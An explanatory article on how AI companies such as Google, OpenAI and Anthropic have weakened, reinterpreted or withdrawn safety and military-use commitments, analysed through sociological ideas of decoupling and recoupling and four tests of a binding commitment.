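# How AI developers weaken or withdraw binding safety commitments, and what makes such commitments last

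## What does it mean for a safety commitment to bind, and to stop binding?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have made public promises about what they will not build, what they will test and when they will hold a product back. Google made one of the earliest in 2018, when it pledged not to develop AI for weapons. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, followed in 2023 with more detailed promises, many of them about models they had not yet built. For some time, these commitments required little sacrifice from the companies. As the technology became more capable and profitable, some commitments began to conflict with contracts, releases or budgets, and companies rewrote them, left them without resources or dropped them. Google removed its weapons pledge in 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell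 behind.

Many of these promises appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to guide someone with basic scientific training through producing a pathogen. A threshold paired with a required response forms an if-then commitment: if a model turns out to have the ability, the company will have specified protections in place before it goes further. Such commitments are attractive because they let a company keep building while stating in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP),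 in September 2023. OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of their own.

### Rules on paper and rules in use

Sociologists have studied for half a century how an organisation can keep a formal rule but work differently in practice. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) tried to explain why modern organisations have so many formal policies, offices and procedures, when earlier researchers had found that people often broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. They argued that organisations adopt many of these structures because the surrounding society regards them as proper. A firm with a personnel department or a safety programme looks responsible, which brings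 it legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the department or programme improves anything. Meyer and Rowan called the beliefs behind such structures "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking their effects.

A rule that earns an organisation respect from outsiders may only hinder its work. General rules fit particular cases badly, and rules adopted to please different audiences can contradict each other. An organisation in this position could refuse the rules, cut itself off from outsiders, admit openly that its rules do not work, or promise to reform. Meyer and Rowan thought all four were poor solutions. An organisation that promises reform, for example, concedes that its present arrangements are defective. So organisations tend to do what Meyer and Rowan named decoupling: they keep the rule, carry on the work without regard to it, and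 avoid looking closely enough to expose the gap.

Schools show how policy and conduct can differ. A head can report to the authorities that the school's certified teachers, official curriculum and timetable are all in order, but hardly anyone watches the lessons. Each teacher teaches as seems best, and the school plays down any measure of how much the pupils have learned. Parents, boards and accrediting agencies accept the certificates at face value. Meyer and Rowan called this arrangement a "logic of confidence", in which everybody assumes that everybody else is acting in good faith and inspection would be an insult. They also insisted that the confidence is not a fraud. Staff who believe in the school work hard behind the scenes to make things come out well. Likewise, a gap between an AI company's policy and its conduct does not show that the people who wrote the policy were insincere.

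Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to rely on ceremony most where outsiders cannot easily judge their output, and they listed research and development units among their examples. Protection against rare disasters is an extreme case, because a company with excellent safeguards and one that has only been lucky have the same record of no disasters so far.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, later observed that demands for accountability and transparency increasingly push organisations to bring their practices into line with their policies. They argued that decoupling, usually understood as having a policy that nobody practises, can also mean practising a policy faithfully without achieving its goal. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, set out the standard labels, "policy–practice" decoupling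 for the older idea and "means–ends" decoupling for the newer one. For example, a school that skips the official curriculum shows policy–practice decoupling, while one that teaches all of it to pupils who learn nothing useful shows means–ends decoupling.

An auditor who checks only whether an AI developer complies with its safety framework will miss the means–ends gap. The developer may run every test the framework lists, on time and in full, and the tests may still fail to reveal the ability they were designed to find. Researchers have met the same problem in corporate social responsibility, where *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges them to look beyond whether companies carry out their programmes and study how those programmes affect the environment and society.

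### When a rule for show takes hold

Rules that begin for show sometimes come to govern actual decisions, a process called recoupling. The best-known account of it comes from the sociologist Tim Hallett, who works in a tradition called inhabited institutionalism. In this tradition, outside pressures shape what happens inside an organisation without fully determining it, and much of the rest depends on how the people there deal with one another (Carrigan 2020, *Inhabited institutionalism*).

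For "The Myth Incarnate" (2010), Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school. The school had subscribed to "accountability" in name while teachers ran their classrooms as they liked. Then a new principal began enforcing it, monitoring classrooms closely and pressing teachers to follow common standards. Teachers called the result "turmoil". They were no longer sure what counted as good work or what to expect from one another. Many came to blame the principal and organised against her, though she was enforcing an ideal that the school had professed for years without any trouble.

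Cleckner and Hallett's *Inhabited Institutionalism* suggests that enforcing an accepted rule causes conflict partly when members regard the newly enforced practices as ineffective or insincere. Its example is a company that begins to take its diversity policy seriously. While the policy was only a statement, neither established staff nor the people it was supposed to help had much to object to. Enforcing it may anger established staff who think it unfair and disappoint the people it was supposed to help, who find the new practices inadequate.

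Recoupling can happen without a determined boss. In "From Ritual to Reality" (2010), András Tilcsik studied a post-communist government agency that had adopted a formal budgeting procedure for show while its officials went on dividing the money informally. To keep up the appearance, the agency hired people who were trained in such methods and believed in them. As these recruits gained numbers and influence, the agency began using the procedure to set real budgets. An AI company that sets up a safety team for the sake of its reputation may start a similar process, because it hires people who expect it to keep its promises.

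A compulsory requirement can also stop binding in practice while people still formally comply with it. Duncan studied how school principals carried out state-mandated teacher evaluations. To manage the stress the evaluations caused, principals often let teachers put on a "dog and pony show", and sometimes helped them do it. The observed lesson matched district policy but differed from how the teacher taught the rest of the year. The evaluation still took place, so a check of the paperwork would have found nothing wrong.

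Re-decoupling is the loosening of a rule that had begun to govern decisions, through changes to its text, resources, enforcement or interpretation. Outsiders can usually spot a change of text by comparing versions, but the other changes are harder to see. A company can keep a policy's wording while shrinking the team that runs the tests, failing to act on a breach, or interpreting "adequate safeguards" as something less demanding than most readers had supposed.

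### Four tests of a binding commitment

Only a rule that has governed something can be loosened, so it is necessary to say when a commitment binds. A binding commitment has a stated duty, a recognisable trigger, a real cost when triggered, and someone able to insist on it. That someone need not be a judge. A board, a regulator, a large customer or an independent trustee may do, provided they can find out what happened and can do something about it. Here is an invented clause that passes all four tests:

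> If a model enables untrained volunteers to complete more than half the steps of our simulated chemical-weapons exercise, we will not release it until an outside laboratory confirms that our safeguards block this help. Our safety board receives the results before any release and may stop a release that breaks this rule. The chief executive cannot dismiss the board's members.

A score above one half triggers the company's duty to withhold the model until the laboratory confirms the safeguards. During the delay, the company gives up revenue and its lead over competitors. The board can insist that the company carry out this duty.

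The commitment no longer imposes a duty if "we will not release it until an outside laboratory confirms" is replaced with "we will take the result into account when deciding on appropriate safeguards". The exercise still takes place and the board still reads the score, but the company can release the model the next morning without breaking a promise. The board has nothing to enforce, because almost anything the company does is compatible with having taken the result into account.

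A commitment can include a clear duty to stop but leave the trigger vague, as in "If a model poses an unacceptable risk". The company then decides for itself whether the risk is unacceptable, at the moment when stopping is expensive. It may well judge honestly, but an outsider cannot tell an honest judgement that the risk is acceptable from a convenient one. A precise numerical threshold doesn't help either if nobody runs the test, or if the company tests an early version of the model and releases a later one.

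The cost is harder to remove by editing, because it depends on the company's situation more than on the wording. Suppose the company has no product to sell that comes anywhere near the threshold, or suppose it would have paid for the laboratory's check anyway to reassure its customers. The promise is then perfectly sincere and easy to keep, and it changes no decision. A company can also write the cost out of the text with a competitor clause, a provision that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. With that addition the rule holds while waiting is cheap and lapses when waiting would mean losing ground. (There may be a good argument for such a clause. If the danger arrives through the rival's model anyway, one company's restraint may achieve little.)

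Finally, deleting the two sentences about the board leaves the duty, the trigger and the cost intact, but the only people who can then hold the company to its word are those who stand to lose from keeping it. They might still keep it, since firms do honour promises for the sake of their reputation or because their leaders believe in them, but the commitment lasts only as long as those people want it to. Smaller changes, such as letting the chief executive appoint and dismiss the board or sending the board the results a month after the release, have much the same effect.

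A commitment can meet these tests to varying degrees, and the cost test is hard to apply in advance. Until a model approaches the threshold, nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows whether the company will keep the commitment. One that would hold under pressure can look identical for years to one that would give way, so calling an untested commitment binding is partly a forecast.

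### Loosening, or improving?

When a company changes a safety promise, three quite different things may have happened, and the invented clause can illustrate each of them.

Suppose the company had published only the vague version, with its "unacceptable risk" and "appropriate safeguards", and then deleted it. Critics could fairly complain, because the deletion removes words they might have quoted back at the company. But the promise never bound the company, because no release had ever depended on it, and deleting it would not change the company's practice.

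Suppose instead that the full clause was in force and had already delayed one model by two months. The next model scores 0.6 on the exercise, and that week the company raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. This is re-decoupling, because a rule that had been governing decisions now governs fewer of them, and the company changed it just when it was about to constrain the company again.

In a third version, the company discovers that untrained volunteers can finish more than half the exercise with an ordinary search engine. The clause has been holding back harmless models without protecting anyone. This is means–ends decoupling, because the company fully obeys the rule but the rule doesn't serve its purpose. The company raises the threshold to nine-tenths, the level at which a model adds something a search engine cannot, and the revised rule serves the original aim better than the old one did.

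In the last two versions, the edit to the document is the same, from one half to nine-tenths. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know whether the new rule would still stop the models that the old one was meant to stop, and the company usually holds the evidence on that. The timing of the change helps but isn't conclusive, because a company may only find out that a test is bad when a model first does well on it. A single revision can also correct a faulty test in one paragraph and remove the board's veto in the next.

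People disagree on this point about several real cases. When Google dropped its weapons pledge and when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, each company argued that the world had changed since it wrote the commitment. Critics replied that each had abandoned a promise once keeping it required a sacrifice.

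## Why did Google drop its pledge against weapons work?

Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons came out of a dispute over one military contract. In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone footage, because analysts couldn't keep up with the volume. Google supplied software that identified objects such as vehicles in the video. Most of its staff learned of this from the press in March 2018. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of them signed a petition in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned in May. Gizmodo, which broke the story, put the number of resignations at about a dozen. Managers told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked internal emails included a forecast that it would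 grow to as much as $250 million a year.

In early June Google told staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. AP reported that Pichai published the company's AI Principles days after Google confirmed that decision. So Google gave up Maven because its staff objected, before it had any written rule against such work.

### What the 2018 text ruled out

Pichai called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", a line that Coldewey (2018), in *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*, quoted at the time. Most of the principles were aims, such as avoiding unfair bias. The prohibitions stood in a separate list in Google's *AI Principles*, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue". Google promised not to "design or deploy" AI in four areas:

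- technologies likely to cause overall harm, with an exception where Google believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks";
- weapons, and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

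Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had co-written an academics' letter against Google's military work, thought the weapons promise was "really strong" but the surveillance promise was too loose, asking, "Who and what dictates the norm?" Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles* reproduced his remarks.

The weapons pledge also had a gap, because it depended on a technology's principal purpose, and much of what Google sells to large customers has no principal purpose. A rented server can run a payroll or sort a list of targets. Google's reviewers were also supposed to consider whether the company was offering a general-purpose tool or building something to order. Digital Trends noted that Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with governments and the military in fields such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. It was unclear whether the text would have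 ruled out Maven. A Google representative told The Verge that the company would have stayed out of the project had the principles existed earlier, but also described the work as non-offensive.

### Did the pledge ever bind?

There is some evidence that the pledge affected Google's decisions. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and said this was partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. The other reason it gave was that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might have lost the contract anyway. That December it announced that it would not sell a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions.

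Google did accept contracts to provide cloud services to military customers. In March 2019 The Intercept reported that another company would take over Google's part of Maven and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry. In 2022 Google took a share of JEDI's successor, a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

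Nimbus caused the worst of the internal disputes. Google said the contract did not cover sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. The New York Times later reported that Google's lawyers had warned, before the company signed, that Israel might use the services in ways linked to human rights violations. In April 2024 staff held sit-ins at two offices, and Google fired about 50 people. The next month some 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts. Many of them had a particular reason to object, because when DeepMind's founders sold the laboratory to Google in 2014, they reportedly obtained a promise that the military would never use its technology.

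This doesn't prove that Google broke its pledge, which hardly covered general-purpose services. Judged by the four tests of a binding commitment, the pledge set a clear duty, but its trigger was clear only for custom-built weapons and useless for cloud computing. The pledge had a real cost at least once, if Google's account of JEDI is right. It was weakest on the fourth test, because Google's own committees reviewed projects, and an outside ethics council announced in 2019 lasted about a week before a row over its membership ended it. Only staff had ever forced the company to stop anything, and by 2024 Google was prepared to dismiss those who tried. The pledge probably kept Google from building weapons to order, so removing it was a re-decoupling, though of a narrower rule than the public had understood.

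### The change of 4 February 2025

Google announced its revised principles in *Responsible AI*, a post by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president. It published a revised Frontier Safety Framework the same day. Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue, including the clauses on weapons and surveillance, and replaced the 2018 text with three broad "tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Hassabis and Manyika did not mention weapons or surveillance in the post, or say that the list had been removed.

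Google kept two parts of the old text in altered form. It promised to "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which had been the fourth prohibition, and to assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks". In 2018 that comparison had applied only to the first category, and weapons were prohibited whatever the benefits. After the change, Google could weigh the benefits and risks of a weapons project as it would for any other project, and an outsider would find it very hard to show that the company had weighed them wrongly.

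Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks, which Google could follow in place of rules it had written alone. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They believed that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing democratic values should help to support national security.

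Human Rights Watch objected that Google was abandoning limits it had set for itself, and argued that this showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Amnesty International also condemned the decision. Parul Koul, a Google engineer who led the Alphabet Workers Union, complained that the company had not consulted its employees or the public. But Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told an audience of military veterans that he was glad of the change. He had never understood how an American company could refuse to help its own country's soldiers, and he thought the United States needed to stay ahead of China.

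The argument about democracies is reasonable, but it supports a smaller change than the one Google made. If hostile states equip their armies with AI, a democracy whose best engineers refuse to help will be weaker, and its soldiers may end up with worse systems that are less able to tell combatants from civilians. But the 2018 text already allowed work on cyber defence, logistics and training, and Google could have added an exception for, say, defensive weapons or systems that keep a person in charge of each strike. Competition with China also doesn't explain why a company in a democracy should drop a promise to avoid surveillance that violates international norms.

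### What Google has accepted since

*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon awarded contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI in July 2025. The contracts became public only after The Intercept sued for them. Each was worth up to $200 million, and the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The intended applications included logistics, intelligence and "warfighting".

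That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff that ran on Google's Gemini models. Constantin (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that it grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million a day by June 2026. The platform added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August.

On Monday 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter urging him to refuse classified work, warning that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Google signed a deal with the Pentagon at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose" and gives the company no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making",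 according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Within days, the Pentagon listed Google among eight companies whose AI it would run on classified networks.

Accounts differ on whether the deal contains any limits. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, which relied on a single anonymous source and was written before Google had commented, described the deal as having no exceptions for surveillance or autonomous weapons. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) relays an October BBC report that the agreement rules out both uses without "appropriate" human oversight and control. The BBC's version is later and closer to the agreement's wording, and it matches what Google's spokesperson told the Washington Examiner in April. The clause is still weak by the four tests, because nobody has defined "appropriate" and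 Google has signed away any right to insist on its own reading.

Several employees have left over these contracts. A director resigned in June, and the safety researcher Alex Turner followed after months of urging stronger restrictions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). In October the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's existing military contracts, not from fear of a future AI catastrophe (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left the same month, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was using its models. Google replied that it reviews all public-sector contracts under its AI Principles and acceptable-use policies, and that staff can raise concerns safely.

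### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI had loosened a similar limit a year before Google. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version still banned using its services to harm people or develop weapons, but dropped the words "military and warfare". The Intercept noticed the edit two days later. OpenAI said that it wanted clearer and more general rules, and that the old wording seemed to forbid work it considered worthwhile, such as a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure open-source software.

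That explanation is at least partly convincing. A ban on all military work is a crude way to prevent injury, because it excludes an army's accountants and network defenders as well as its gunners. But the edit removed the only term in the policy that an outsider could apply without knowing what the customer was doing. OpenAI worked with the arms maker Anduril on drone defences in late 2024, and in February 2026 it agreed to supply classified networks. According to The Next Web, it negotiated some limits on domestic surveillance as part of that deal.

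### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic sold to the military from early on, with limits written into its terms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is the most detailed record of what happened to those limits. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for these agencies was looser than the commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

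In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and refused to drop those two. (Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, following press reports, traces the demand to Anthropic's questions about how the military had used Claude in the operation against Nicolás Maduro. That operation took place in January 2026, and the court record puts the demand some months earlier.)

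Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin remarked that these threats implied Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

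Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation came days later, under two laws.

The government argues that a company should not decide how the armed forces use a tool they depend on. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Anthropic was free to decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. A Pentagon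 official also recalled Anthropic suggesting that the department could phone for an exception to one of the limits, which would alarm anyone planning an operation.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Lin struck down the first. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and gone beyond the statute. She accepted, however, that the department may buy its AI from whomever it likes. She also found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it.

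On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expected the court to agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

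### Why one limit gave way

Google probably dropped the pledge because its staff, not its managers, had wanted it. The managers had been content to work on Maven, but staff forced the pledge on them, and it lasted while they were afraid of losing those staff. A petition helped to end a contract in 2018, but in 2026 Google signed one on the day the letter arrived. At Anthropic, the chief executive defended the limits, and the company told the court that giving them up "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

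The limits also differed in breadth. Google's list could interfere with a large and growing government business while its rivals were competing for the same contracts. Anthropic was defending two exclusions after conceding most of the rest, and Amodei said the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of its customers. Refusing may have brought in some business. In its April statement, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals court cited a message in which Amodei told staff that the public saw them "as the heroes" and that Claude had reached second place in the app store. However, Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, and Amodei had heard Hegseth's threat before he refused.

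Like Google, Anthropic has withdrawn a safety commitment. It dropped its commitment to pause development in the same month that it defied Hegseth. Its military limits were also weaker in practice than the fight over them suggests. Lin found that they were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. Its real power was to refuse to sign a contract without the limits, and when it did so, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, including Google.

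## What became of the computing power and safety teams OpenAI promised?

OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research is harder to track than Google's weapons pledge, whose deletion anyone could confirm by comparing two versions of a web page. OpenAI's announcement is still online, and the company later said it was keeping the promise. But the team the announcement centred on lasted less than a year, and OpenAI has since broken up or reorganised several other safety teams.

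### The promise of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, announced a team to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what humans intend, for systems much smarter than people. Developers relied on people to judge a model's answers during training, a method that fails once people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power ("compute") to let it work on the rest of the problem. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and set a four-year deadline.

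For this work OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). He left out the words "secured to date", as did many later accounts, but they make the promise much smaller by limiting it to computing power OpenAI had already secured.

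As an invented example, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, where a unit is a fixed number of hours on its chips. Its 20% pledge would give the team 20 units in total, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company grew and had 300 units to use in one later year and 900 in another, the team's 5 units would be 1.7% and then 0.6% of the total, even though the company was keeping its promise. If it had instead promised 20% of each year's compute, the team would get 60 units in the first of those years and 180 in the second.

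| Company's compute in the year | Fixed pledge: 5 units a year | 20% of each year's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 5% of the total | 20 units |
| 300 units | 1.7% of the total | 60 units |
| 900 units | 0.6% of the total | 180 units |

In the last row, the generous reading gives the team 36 times as much computing power as the narrow one. The wording favours the narrow reading, because "to date" limits the pledge to a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Still, "secured" might have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, and some readers at the time thought the pledge covered a fifth of nearly all the computing power the company would use over four years.

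The timetable was also unclear. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that nobody had explained how to calculate the amount. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until the middle of 2026 and still said it was on schedule.

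### What the team received

Six people who knew the team's work told Kahn, the AI editor of Fortune, that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between, but all six said the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI answered Kahn's questions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

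Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023. That month OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back within days. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough standing in the company to secure compute for it. Another source, however, said the team had been short of compute from the start.

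If the majority is right, the pledge had some influence on budgets until it lost its defender, which would make this a re-decoupling, while the dissenter's view is that the compute promise was decoupled from the beginning. Either way, the pledge was weakest on the fourth test of a binding commitment, which is whether someone is able to insist that it be kept. OpenAI had named nobody outside the company to check the spending, so the team depended on Sutskever's influence with a chief executive he had tried to remove.

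Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* recounts that Leike wrote he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time. He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining 25 or so members that it was closing the team and moving them to other work.

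Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", which Kahn took to mean more effort on models under development and less on theories about future ones. This approach is reasonable, because engineers can learn a lot from systems they can test, but it differs from the programme OpenAI had announced. OpenAI set up Superalignment because methods that work on current models might fail on much smarter ones.

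It is hard to show that OpenAI had broken the letter of its promise by then, because only ten of the 48 months had passed. Even on an equal yearly schedule, the team was owed between 4 and 5 of the 20 hypothetical units. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That share could still satisfy the narrow reading of the 20% promise, which requires 5 units a year. In a year when the company had 300 units, 1–2% would be 3 to 6 units. The refused requests are better evidence than the percentages. OpenAI kept refusing the team's requests for compute while the team was far below its promised total, so the pledge can't have determined its budget.

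In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib considered whether OpenAI might have closed the team for an innocent reason, such as having solved the problem or learned that it would never build anything so dangerous. He thought not, because Sutskever and Leike could then have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable rather than leave. He also argued that even if OpenAI's leaders had sincerely become less worried, it was reckless to close the team ten months after calling the danger existential. His inference is stronger for Leike, who gave his reasons for leaving, than for Sutskever, who might have left after the failed attempt to remove Altman regardless of his views on safety. Salib also gave little weight to the possibility that the work would continue elsewhere in the company, which became OpenAI's main defence.

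### The promise grows wider and easier to keep

That summer five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on AI safety research. Their letter (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024) also left out the qualifier "secured to date". NDTV reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would uphold the promise over multiple years. He wrote that the company had always meant it for safety work in general rather than for one team. On 1 August Altman likewise described it as a commitment to "safety efforts across the entire company".

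OpenAI's point about the team has some support in the 2023 announcement, which called Superalignment OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and said that many teams would contribute. But the announcement reserved the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It described work on misuse, bias and the safety of products such as ChatGPT as existing work that the new team's research would add to. OpenAI left the original page unchanged but loosened the commitment by reinterpreting it. Under the 2024 version, it can count compute that it would have used anyway to check its ordinary products.

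The wider promise becomes even easier to keep as computing power grows. In a year with 900 units, a company could supply all 20 promised units with 2.2% of its compute, and routine safety testing might use that much. So OpenAI may well be keeping its promise, as it says, but the promise may no longer affect any decision.

OpenAI's current and former staff were best placed to dispute its account, but they had reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back shares from anyone who criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Many safety staff left anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that some 30 people had worked on the safety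 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person across most kinds of work, and that about 16 remained by August 2024. He didn't think the departures were coordinated, and described people "individually giving up".

### The teams that came after

OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage had advised the company on how well prepared it and the world were for AGI, and he concluded as he left that neither was ready. He wanted to publish more freely than a company would allow. He did not accuse OpenAI of pushing him out, and he wrote warmly about its growing investment in safety culture. The team's economists moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, and the rest of the staff moved to other teams. Some of their projects went to Joshua Achiam, who was building a team called Mission Alignment.

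Mission Alignment lasted about sixteen months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed in February 2026 that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the transfers to Ropek for *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). Achiam resigned in July. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and its seven people could hardly have replaced Superalignment, a research group of 25, though Gizmodo described it as an apparent successor. It is more telling that the projects Achiam took over from AGI Readiness lost their team twice in a year and a half.

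The Preparedness team had a more direct part in OpenAI's decisions. It assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks, and the company's Preparedness Framework depends on those assessments. Aleksander Mądry set up the team in 2023, and OpenAI moved him to another research role the following summer, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Its most recent head was Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February 2026.

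In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. Heidecke's work had included the preparedness tests. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader, by Stan's count in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026).

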